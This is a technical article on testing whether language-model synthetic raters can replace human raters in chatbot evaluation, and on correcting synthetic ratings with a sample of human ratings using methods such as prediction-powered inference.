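Even if the estimate were perfectly accurate, people could still object to substitution on the grounds that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. A flawless opinion poll could predict the result of an election, but few people would accept it in place of the vote. Amin and colleagues write that in high-stakes settings, direct judgment by the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy, and that their results don't justify replacing such participation.

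Unlike an estimate of their answers, people who take part can also object to the question, point out a harm that the rubric omits, or change their minds after hearing from others. A model that predicts how many disabled users would call a reply offensive still uses the developer's definition of "offensive".

Ordinary rating work offers little of this, however. Amin and colleagues paid the non-binary participants they recruited for direct labels $1.40 to rate 24 comments, and the ratings gave them no control over any moderation policy. Replacing such labels with a model's estimates takes away less influence than the word "participation" suggests. The argument from legitimacy is strongest where people help decide what counts as harm, and it is no reason to think that five raters measure a group's opinion accurately. A company could let disabled users help write its harassment policy and then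 use a model to estimate their reactions to 100,000 replies, or it could pay disabled raters for every label and give them no say in the policy.

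## Tests to run before replacing human raters

An evaluator can check a synthetic rater only against human ratings, so every test needs items that people have already rated. The tests differ in how many people must rate each item and whether the same people must rate every item. They also find different errors, so a synthetic rater can pass one test and fail another on the same data.

### A baseline without a language model

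Predicting 59% of people's answers correctly could be impressive or trivial, depending on how hard the answers are to guess. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured that difficulty with a lookup table. They split a survey's respondents in half and used the first half to find the most common answer for each combination of characteristics, such as age, education and politics. If a combination was too rare, the table used the most common answer from a broader group or from everyone. They then used the table to predict the second half's answers, and had four models answer as the same people. The test covered ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries.

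| Correct predictions | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single answer | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, top answer from a stated distribution | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single answer | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, top answer from a stated distribution | 58.2% | 26.7% |

No model beat the table on either survey. A logistic regression on the same characteristics did better still on the American questions, at 62.2%.

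Accuracy penalizes a rater whose answers vary as people's do. Suppose 60% of people with a given profile choose one answer and 40% choose another. The table always predicts the first answer and is right 60% of the time. A perfect imitation gives each answer as often as people do, so it matches a random person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It is fairer to ask the model for a probability for each answer and measure how much it gives to the one each person actually chose. The table still beat all four models on this measure, but Sonnet's typical probability was only about 3% lower than the table's on both surveys.

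A lookup table requires many answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues had answers from 14,704 Americans and 91,774 people worldwide, but nobody has such data for a new chatbot reply. The best baseline is then the average rating of other replies. In Xu and colleagues' study of politeness ratings, the dataset average beat all four models. A synthetic rater that can't beat that average adds no information about the particular reply.

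An evaluator can use the same survey data to test for over-determination by comparing how much of the variance a characteristic explains in people's answers and in the model's. When the models stated distributions, their overall results on the American survey were very close to people's, but they still exaggerated most of the differences between groups. In an extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in people's confidence in banks and up to 67% in the models' answers. Among people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

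When asked for single answers, Sonnet misidentified the most extreme group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A developer who used it this way to find out which users a chatbot offends most could easily protect the wrong people.

### The human-human ceiling

Because people disagree, no synthetic rater can match every human rating. The human-human ceiling, meaning the agreement people reach with one another, provides a realistic target. Researchers often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha:

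α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement chance would produce. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Evaluators commonly compare the model with the median of several people's ratings, but compare people with each other in pairs. This favours the model, because a median contains less individual noise than one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding out each person in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. The method works best with at least four raters per item.

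Comparing people with the median of the other raters, instead of with each other, can reverse a result. Six people rated how well 400 notes by programmers explained why they had changed some code. GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.75, which looks better than the 0.69 agreement between people. But held-out people's agreement with the median of the rest was 0.78. He, Shan and colleagues made nine such comparisons on three software benchmarks. The best judge from each original study scored below the held-out people in all nine, although the gap on one benchmark could be due to chance. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

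### Splitting results by how far people agree

An overall figure combines items that people find easy with items that divide them. The table splits the ratings of the programmers' notes by the gap between the highest and lowest human ratings on a five-point scale.

| Human ratings | Share of notes | GPT-4's agreement with the median | Held-out person's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
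| One point apart | 29% | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 fell furthest behind human raters on the notes they rated unanimously. Errors on these notes are the most worrying because disagreement among raters can't explain them. The human agreement of 1.00 overstates the gap, since the researchers chose these notes for their identical ratings. When the held-out person's ratings weren't used to choose the notes, human agreement was 0.76, but GPT-4 still did significantly worse.

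Selecting items because human raters disagreed on them can make a model look better than the humans, which may explain GPT-4's apparent lead on the most disputed notes. Suppose three people rate a reply 1, 3 and 5. The first and last ratings are each three points from the median of the other two, and the middle one matches it, so the average human error is two points. A model that answers 3 has no error, and one that answers 2 or 4 is off by one. The human error is high because the evaluator chose the item for the humans' disagreement, without regard to the model's rating.

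He, Shan and colleagues confirmed this selection effect by putting a person in the model's place. They had found that GPT-4-turbo led people by 0.43 on the most disputed summaries of computer code. A person whose ratings were not used to choose the disputed summaries led the other raters by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo led those same raters by only 0.26 and 0.30. The benchmarks contain no safety or offensiveness ratings, so the gaps may differ in size for those ratings, but the selection effect arises wherever evaluators sort items this way.

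Evaluators who need one number can use Human-Ceiling Agreement, which the same paper introduces. For each item, D is the model's average distance from individual human ratings, C is the average distance between those human ratings, and R is a random scorer's distance from them. The weight w is R − C, or zero if C exceeds R.

Score = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

A model scores 0 if its ratings are as far from people's as random ratings are, and 1 if they are as close to people's as people's are to each other. Suppose the five points of a scale are equally common overall, people rate one item 5, 5, 5 and another 4, 4, 3, and a model answers 4 both times. The average distance between a person's rating and a random one, R, is 2 for the first item and 1.33 for the second. The average distance between two people's ratings, C, is 0 and 0.67, and the average distance between the model's rating and a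 person's, D, is 1 and 0.33. The score is the sum of (R − C) × (R − D) over the items, divided by the sum of (R − C)², which gives (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1)/(2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. An item that people rated 1, 3 and 5 would have no weight because C is larger than R, so the score is useless for measuring disagreement.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with held-out people into a yes-or-no decision. At least three people must rate the same 50 to 100 items. The test then has five steps:

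1. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the other people's labels, and how well the model's label does. With categories, the match is the share of the others who chose the same label.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
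3. Subtract a tolerance, ε, from the person's share to allow for the higher cost of human work, and test whether the model's share is significantly above the result. The recommended ε is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Do the same for every other person, and make the significance threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests.
5. Pass the model if it beats at least half of the people.

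For each person, the test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

where d is the person's share minus the model's share, s is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n is the number of items. A strongly negative value favours the model.

Suppose three crowd workers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and a language model each label the same 100 replies safe or unsafe. The workers all agree on 70 replies, and the model's label differs from theirs on eight of those. Ana disagrees with the other two workers on 14 replies, Ben on ten and Cleo on six. The model's label matches the majority's on ten of Ana's 14, seven of Ben's ten and three of Cleo's six.

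When Ana is set aside, the model does better than she does on the ten replies where it agrees with Ben and Cleo and she doesn't, and she does better on the eight where the model disagrees with all three raters. They tie on the other 82, either because the model and Ana gave the same label or because Ben and Cleo disagreed. The model therefore does at least as well as Ana on 92% of replies, and she does at least as well as the model on 90%.

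| Person set aside | Model at least as good | Person at least as good | t with ε = 0.1 | p-value | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92% | 90% | −2.8 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Ben | 92% | 93% | −2.3 | 0.011 | Yes |
| Cleo | 92% | 97% | −1.5 | 0.066 | No |

After the correction for three tests, the thresholds are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The model beats two of the three people, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes.

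The result depends heavily on the tolerance, ε. In this example, the model beats nobody with ε at 0 and all three people with ε at 0.2, so evaluators should fix ε before they see the results. Experts get the largest tolerance because their time costs the most, which is odd because developers often hire them for tasks where mistakes are most serious. However, Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high.

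A model can also pass the test while missing minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score. Suppose each of three people objects to 30% of replies, independently of the others, and a model never objects. The model does better than the person set aside when only that person objects, which happens on 14.7% of replies (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7), and worse when all three object, which happens on 2.7%. On 100 replies with these proportions, the model passes even with no tolerance, although its labels give an objection rate of 0% instead of 30%. Calderon and colleagues propose modified versions of the test for unbalanced labels and for minority opinions.

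Three human raters reveal little about the public. Adding more items for them to rate doesn't help, because the statistical test accounts for uncertainty from sampling the items but not from the choice of raters.

In Calderon and colleagues' own trials of six models, most of them from 2024, results varied with the task. On a dataset in which experts compared two chatbot conversations, no model passed without examples in the prompt, even with ε at 0.2. GPT-4o passed overall when it rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. But when the researchers split those ratings into ten aspects, all six models passed on sensitivity and failed on four other aspects, many of which required more emotional understanding.

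### When raters share no items

Many datasets can't support the alternative annotator test, because each person rates only a few items or the dataset doesn't identify the raters. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version for such data that works with as few as three human ratings per item.

The method draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, replaces one rating per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It then adds a margin to the change in alpha. With three ratings per item, the margin is

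ε = 0.1 × (1 − α)

where α is the agreement among people. The researchers repeat this 300 times. The model passes if the change plus the margin is above zero in at least about 95% of the repeats, meaning that any loss of agreement is probably smaller than the margin.

In simulations with 100 items and known correct labels, 88% of the models that were more accurate than people passed the test, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of images with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 pairings passed.

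The margin makes the test lenient on subjective tasks. When human alpha is 0.90, the margin is 0.01, but when it is 0.20, the margin is 0.08, so alpha can fall to 0.12. Replacing one rating in three affects two of the three pairs of raters. If the model uses each label as often as people do, alpha after the replacement is (0.20 + 2a)/3, where a is the model's agreement with a typical person. This equals 0.12 when a = 0.08, so with enough items, a model could pass while agreeing with people less than half as well as they agree with each other. When human agreement is even lower, random labels can pass, which is why Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2.

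Human alpha on DICES-350 is 0.20, right at that limit. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the dataset's creators had dropped. Four models passed with their best prompts: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

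A developer who tested only the combined ratings would have approved all four models. But the failures were narrow, and a few failures are likely by chance when each model is tested 13 times, especially with only 22 Latinx raters. The failures are a reason to recruit more Latinx raters before relying on those three models, but they don't establish that the models misjudge that group.

### Testing for equivalence

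A model that agrees with people more than they agree with one another passes both the alternative annotator test and AltRA. In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues report, replacing a person with the model raised alpha. A higher alpha is useful if the aim is one reliable label per item, but it can be a sign of variance compression if the aim is to record how much people differ.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalence test, which a model fails if it changes agreement between raters too much in either direction. The test needs at least 80 items, all rated by two separate groups of people. The researchers calculate agreement (alpha) for the first group, then replace one person at a time with the model and average the results. The permitted change is a fraction of the difference in alpha between the two human groups. Two one-sided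 tests check that the actual change is within this limit in both directions. The researchers tried the method with GPT-4o mini.

| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini as a substitute | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels as a substitute | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Permitted change | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o mini's result | Pass (p = 0.004) | Fail (p = 0.155) |

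He, Leng and colleagues attribute the failure on truthfulness to the knowledge that fact-checking requires. The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. The model changed alpha by only 0.002, and even random labels lowered it by 0.008, well inside the permitted change. With 43 people in the group, replacing one hardly affects alpha, so the test had little chance of distinguishing a good substitute from a bad one. People also agreed so little that there was almost no common judgment to imitate.

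The test also treats every random resample of the items as a new observation, so running more resamples can lower the p-value without any new ratings. If the two human groups happen to have the same alpha, the permitted change is zero, so even a perfect imitation will fail.

Omar and colleagues describe an equivalence version of AltRA that avoids both problems, but it needs far more data. In simulations where the model was exactly as accurate as people, the model passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. A failure on a small sample therefore doesn't show that the model differs from people.

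### Psychometric tests

These agreement tests don't show whether a synthetic respondent's answers fit together as a person's do. Testing that requires many answers from each person. *Plausible but Not Valid* used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had each answered 68 questions about their work, and collected answers from 37 models that were given real employees' profiles.

One of its tests trains a classifier to tell synthetic questionnaires from human ones. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a random synthetic questionnaire as more likely to be synthetic than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The median across the models was 0.99.

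A classifier can detect harmless differences as well as serious ones, so other results are needed to interpret this one. Here the differences were substantial. The standard deviation of answers within one questionnaire was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people. A formula built on synthetic respondents to predict one answer from others had an average R² of −0.14 when applied to real people, which is worse than predicting the average answer for everyone. A formula built on human data reached 0.28.

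Another test compares factor structure, the pattern of the questions' loadings. A common measure is Tucker's phi:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where x and y are a question's loadings for people and for the model. High values can mislead. If the human loadings on four questions are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and the model has them in exactly the reverse order, phi is still 0.94, simply because all the loadings are positive. An evaluator should therefore shuffle the questions many times and check that the real value is higher than most of the shuffled ones. The ten models that matched the human pattern no better than chance on the questionnaire about engagement at work failed this check.

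The audit also tested chains of influence, such as attitudes to change affecting performance through engagement. The synthetic data showed a significant effect for four of the seven chains that had none in the human data. Some of those effects may be real but too small to detect in 263 people. A researcher with only the synthetic data would still have reported four findings that the human data don't support.

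A statistical model can match the human patterns at least as well as a language model. The best language model scored 0.81 on the audit's combined similarity score. A Gaussian copula fitted to other employees, which reproduces the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82. The real answers of the same people scored 0.89. Neither instructions to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap.

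Test-retest reliability is how stable answers are when someone faces the same questions again. Comparing a model with human raters on this measure requires people who have answered twice, and the model should be as stable as they are, but no more so. When Chen and colleagues ran identical American survey prompts twice, Sonnet changed 1.1% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2.6%. People in Bang and colleagues' surveys switched sides on 8% of issues within ten days. The two studies asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why near-perfect repeatability isn't evidence that a model answers like a person.

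### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Evaluators without human ratings sometimes check one model against others, but models can agree with each other and all misjudge what people think. For example, if five models estimate that between 30% and 34% of people object to a reply, and the true figure is 59%, every estimate is at least 25 percentage points too low.

When two judges agree more often, their shared verdicts can be less reliable. Suppose two judges each judge 80% of replies correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of replies (0.8² + 0.2²), and 94% of their shared verdicts are correct (0.64/0.68). If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, but only 80% of their shared verdicts are correct. An evaluator who sees only the labels would probably trust the judges more in the second case.

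Real models share errors, as the study of nine judges found. The four models that Chen and colleagues tested came from two companies and differed greatly in size, but all four tended to exaggerate the effect of group membership. Checking one model against another would probably have confirmed the first one's stereotypes.

Letting models confer or vote doesn't reliably help either. He, Shan and colleagues tested two systems that combine several judgments from GPT-5.4-mini. When rating how well programmers' notes explained a change, the model alone had a Human-Ceiling Agreement of 0.62. The system whose agents negotiate a score reached 0.53, and the one that combines several judging strategies reached 0.05, barely better than random. Both systems matched people when rating the readability of code, but human agreement on that benchmark was barely above random scoring.

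### When to repeat the tests

A passing result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of item tested, so it is better to repeat the tests when any of these changes than at fixed intervals.

After a change of model, an evaluator can repeat the tests without collecting new human ratings by running the new version on the old items. Even a more capable model should be retested, since Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku did in Chen and colleagues' tests. Companies may also update a hosted model without changing its name, so it is sensible to run a small fixed set of items with every evaluation and compare the answers with earlier ones.

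Small changes to a prompt also justify repeating a test. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 10% to 11% of Sonnet's and Haiku's answers on the American survey, and 14% to 23% on the international one. Rewriting a list of characteristics as a sentence changed about 9%. Both effects were several times larger than the differences between identical runs.

New kinds of items require new human ratings. Calderon and colleagues found that some models rated the colour of skin lesions well enough to pass but struggled with their shape. Similarly, a model that passed a test on rating insults needs another test before it rates medical advice. For AltRA, about 100 items with at least three ratings each is a reasonable start. Measuring subgroups or the full distribution takes many more people.

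Testing a model with several prompts raises the risk that it passes by luck. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing with one prompt, trying five raises that chance to about 23% if the results are independent (1 − 0.95⁵). In Omar and colleagues' study, the number of pairings that passed rose from 71 to 95 when they counted each model's best prompt. Some of the extra passes may reflect better prompts and others luck. Evaluators can limit this risk by choosing the prompt on one set of items and testing it once on another.

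### Matching the tests to the estimand

Besides the usual six estimands, the table includes the majority's label for each item, which developers often use as training data. Checking a ranking requires human ratings of both systems, because the judge's error may differ between them.

| Estimand | Human ratings needed | Tests required | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label for each item | At least three per item | Alternative annotator test or AltRA; results split by human agreement | Agreement with other models |
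| Mean rating | A random sample of the target group | Size and direction of the error in the mean, with a confidence interval; comparison with a simple baseline | Passing the alternative annotator test |
| Full distribution | Many per item | Earth mover's distance; comparison of variances; an equivalence test if there are enough items | A correct mean |
| Subgroup mean | Many people from each group | Error in each group's mean and in the differences between groups; variance explained by the profile; measurement invariance | A pass on the combined ratings |
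| One person's rating | Several ratings from each person | Correlation across people; comparison with a demographic baseline; test-retest reliability | A correct overall distribution |
| Ranking of two systems | Ratings of both systems' replies | Difference between the judge's errors on the two systems | Low average error on one system |
| Correlations between items | The same people rating many items | Comparison of correlations and of the participation ratio; factor structure against shuffled items; a classifier | Correct distributions for single items |

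## Correcting synthetic ratings with a sample of human ratings

A synthetic rater that fails the tests for replacing people can still be useful alongside them. An evaluator can have people rate a random sample of replies, measure how much the synthetic ratings differ from the human ratings, and use that difference to correct the estimate for all the replies. This method, called rectification, works even when the synthetic rater is badly biased.

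*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts statistical correction with a common practice called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show once that a model's answers resemble people's, then use the model alone on related questions. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models gave apparently strong evidence for this practice by reproducing up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant among people.

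Substituting a model for human raters without correcting its ratings is safe only under two conditions. The model must not have seen the test questions in training, because it may do worse on new ones. Its errors must also be unrelated to what the evaluator is comparing, because errors that cancel out overall can still distort the gap between two groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

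Validating the model once also wastes data. Kim notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that evaluators collect human ratings to justify using the model, then leave those ratings out of the final estimate.

### Double sampling

Survey statisticians had to weigh cost against accuracy long before language models existed. In double sampling, also called two-phase sampling, they take a cheap measure on everyone and an accurate one on a subsample. Neyman introduced the idea in 1938, according to *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021). A medical study might record every patient's age and sex but run an expensive laboratory test on only some patients.

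Double sampling applied to a machine learning model's predictions is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed this method in 2023, and *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) identifies it as the "difference estimator" that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976.

### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a developer has a synthetic rater judge 10,000 chatbot replies, and it calls 30% of them unsafe. The developer then picks another 200 replies at random and has each one rated by a randomly chosen person and by the synthetic rater. People call 40% of the 200 unsafe, and the synthetic rater calls 28% unsafe. The synthetic rater is 12 percentage points too low on these replies, so the developer adds 12 points to the original 30%, for a corrected estimate of 42%.

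Let Y be a human rating and F a synthetic one. The estimate is

mean of F over the N replies + mean of (Y − F) over the n replies

The synthetic rater's average error enters the two terms with opposite signs, so it cancels on average, however large it is. The estimate also equals the human average of 40% plus 2 points, which is how much higher the synthetic rater's figure is for the 10,000 replies than for the 200. The synthetic ratings suggest that the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of unsafe replies than the 10,000, and the formula adjusts for that.

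The variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

With many synthetic ratings, the first term is close to zero, and the precision depends on how closely the synthetic ratings follow the human ones. If the synthetic ratings follow poorly, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human ratings alone. For example, if Y and F have the same variance and a correlation of 0.3, Var(Y − F) is 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 times Var(Y), because subtracting a weakly related number from each human rating mostly adds noise.

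The tuned version, which *PPI++* (2023) introduced, avoids this by giving the synthetic ratings a weight, λ:

mean of Y over the n replies + λ × (mean of F over the N replies − mean of F over the n replies)

A λ of 1 gives the untuned estimate, and a λ of 0 ignores the synthetic ratings. In the example, a λ of 0.5 would give 41%. The variance is now λ²Var(F)/N + Var(Y − λF)/n, and it is smallest when

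λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) Var(F)]

With that value, the variance is

(Var(Y)/n) × [1 − r²/(1 + n/N)]

where r is the correlation between human and synthetic ratings. As N grows, n/N approaches zero and the variance approaches (1 − r²)Var(Y)/n. That is the variance of an average of n/(1 − r²) human ratings, so n/(1 − r²) is the effective sample size. The table shows what 100 human ratings are worth with unlimited synthetic ratings. The untuned column assumes that human and synthetic ratings vary equally.

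| Correlation | Tuned | Untuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.6 therefore increases the effective size of the human sample by 56%, and a correlation of 0.3 increases it by about 10%. The number of synthetic ratings rarely matters much. With 200 human ratings and a correlation of 0.6, 10,000 synthetic ratings give an effective sample of 309, and an unlimited number would give 313.

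Adding a constant to every synthetic rating, or halving the spread of the ratings, doesn't change their correlation with human ratings. With this correction, a biased and compressed synthetic rater can therefore be just as useful for estimating a mean as one with the right average and spread, provided it ranks the replies equally well.

Evaluators don't know the best λ, so they have to estimate it from the human sample. *No Free Lunch* challenges the popular claim that the tuned method never does worse than ignoring the model's labels. The risk of doing worse is greatest when the human sample is small and the correlation is weak.

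### What the correction has gained in practice

Reported gains in effective sample size are modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 synthetic decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which is what the formula predicts for a correlation of about 0.35. Persona studies find lower individual-level correlations, between 0.20 and 0.28, which would increase the effective sample size by only 4% to 9%.

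In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested untuned and tuned corrections with 100 human answers to each of three questions, on diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the synthetic estimates were off by an average of 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. The untuned correction reduced the effective sample size by 14% to 73%. The tuned correction increased it by 1% to 14%, and its average error was below 5.5%.

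The synthetic answers contributed little to that improvement. λ averaged 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human averages. The 100 people's answers alone would have given nearly the same accuracy.

On DICES, Guerdan and colleagues found that individual people's ratings correlated at 0.43 with those of GPT-5 personas and at 0.23 with those of GPT-4o mini personas. These correlations would add 23% and 6%. A better model might not add much more. Human agreement on DICES-350 (Krippendorff's alpha) is 0.20, so only about a fifth of the variance in ratings lies between conversations. A synthetic rater that predicted the exact average for every conversation would therefore correlate with single ratings at about √0.20 = 0.45, a gain of 25%. Only information about the individual raters could increase the gain beyond that. Gains should be larger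 where people agree more, as Hullman and colleagues expect for many text-labelling tasks.

### A limit on savings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can at most double the effective size of a human sample if the scores are yes or no, people score a random sample, and the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. Under these conditions, r² can't exceed 0.5, so the effective sample can't exceed 2n, however many judge ratings the evaluator adds, and no other unbiased correction can do better.

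The reason is that such a judge marks too many correct answers as wrong. When it disagrees with a model that is at least as accurate, the judge is wrong at least half the time. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge with the same accuracy marks the chatbot's answers by comparing them with its own. If their mistakes are independent, r² is 0.39, and 100 human-checked answers count as 164. In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge more than halved the number of human ratings needed only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. A slightly weaker limit applies if the judge gives graded scores.

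Without correction, a judge like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 and 10 others right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 others right. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks the models' correct answers as wrong and their wrong answers as correct. It therefore scores A at 90 and B at 85, although their true scores are 90 and 95.

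The limit also matters for chatbots that rarely give unsafe replies. If 1% of replies are unsafe, the limit applies unless a judge agrees with human raters on more than 99% of replies, because at or below that rate at least half of the replies it flags are safe. Few judges of subjective harm are likely to agree with raters that often.

### How many human ratings, and of what

Kim turns the variance formula into a plan for a two-stage study. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give enough precision without a model, and let N be the number of replies the synthetic rater scores, this time including those that people also rate. The number of human ratings needed is

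n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²)

If n* is 200, N is 2,000 and r² is 0.7, then 65 human ratings are enough. But an r² of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.84, far above anything in the persona studies. With GPT-5's correlation of 0.43 on DICES, the evaluator would need 166. Adding synthetic ratings can't reduce that number below n*(1 − r²), which is 163 here. The evaluator has to estimate r² from a pilot study. If the estimate is too high, the study will collect too few human ratings, so it is safer to plan with a low value.

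Human ratings are more useful where the model predicts people badly. In Kim's example, an evaluator has two sets of 500 items and wants the precision that 200 human ratings alone would give. The model predicts human ratings with an r² of 0.8 in the first set and 0.3 in the second. The evaluator needs at least 94 human ratings, 33 from the first set and 61 from the second. Sampling both sets at the same rate would take about 101, so the reduction is small, and it never exceeds 13% in the cases Kim considers.

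Targeting can reduce the number of human ratings needed by far more when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of replies are unsafe, and a judge flags 2% of all replies, including 90% of the unsafe ones. With 1,000 human ratings of randomly chosen replies, the tuned correction is as precise as about 1,660 such ratings used alone. Suppose the evaluator instead spends about 240 of the ratings on flagged replies and the rest on unflagged ones, and weights each set by its share of all replies. The estimate is then as precise as about 5,800 random ratings. The twofold limit doesn't apply because people no longer rate a random sample. However, the 760 unflagged replies would contain fewer than one unsafe reply on average, so the evaluator would need a confidence interval designed for rare events.

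An evaluator who doesn't know in advance where the model fails can collect human ratings in waves, using the results of each wave to choose which items people rate in the next. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains how to do this validly. The evaluator must fix the selection rule beforehand, and every item must always have some chance of being selected.

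### Fine-tuning or correction

Researchers can also use human ratings to train the synthetic rater, but they need separate ratings to measure its error, because a model usually does better on examples it has seen. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction, and got the most accurate estimates when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. The average error was 1.2% of the true value when they used at most 20% of the answers for fine-tuning, and 3.0% when they used at least 60%.

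Fine-tuning on more answers raised the gain in effective sample size only from 0.3% to 1.2%. These gains are probably relative to the answers left for correction. If so, they are too small to make up for the answers used in fine-tuning, and the evaluator would do better to average all 1,000. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the answers for fine-tuning only when the aim is a good model for follow-up questions rather than a corrected estimate.

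### What a simulated respondent is worth

Rectification multiplies the value of a human sample, so it adds little to a very small one. Ten people and a correlation of 0.3 are worth 11. An alternative is to treat the model's prediction as a fixed number of extra people. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, define a model's worth much like rater equivalence, as the number of random respondents whose average would be equally accurate. If n people give an average of x̄ and a model worth m respondents predicts c, the best combination is

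(n·x̄ + m·c) / (n + m)

and it is as accurate on average as n + m people. If 20 people give an average of 40% and a model worth 20 predicts 50%, the combined estimate is 45%.

Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, 16 models were worth between 6 and 23 human respondents each. All 16 together were worth only 25, because they made mostly the same errors. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, the range for individual models was 7 to 49. Adding 23 respondents more than doubles a sample of 20 but barely changes one of 1,000. If synthetic and human ratings have a correlation of 0.3, rectification adds the equivalent of more than 23 respondents once the human sample exceeds about 230.

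Rectification removes the model's bias, while pooling reduces noise but leaves some of the bias in the estimate. A worth of 23 is an average over many questions, and half of the best model's squared error came from its worst tenth of questions. An evaluator who pools ratings on a single high-stakes reply cannot tell whether that reply belongs to the worst tenth.

Showing a model real results from related questions helped more than combining it with other models. On a set of weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents. Combining it with 12 other models added 1.5 respondents, but showing it the real results for half of a poll's questions raised its worth to about 50 respondents on the other half.

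The improvement was larger for subgroups. The same model was worth 27 members of a group by itself and 163 when the prompt included the real result for the whole population. Most of this gain came from cancelling errors shared by the model's predictions for the group and the population. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of women and 45% of everyone will object, and the real overall figure is 38%. Adding the predicted 5-point gap to the real figure gives 43% for women. That calculation alone raised the model's worth to 116. This correction depends on the predicted gap being right, though, and models given personas have exaggerated or reversed some gaps between groups in offensiveness and politeness ratings. Bang and colleagues tested the method mainly on political polls.

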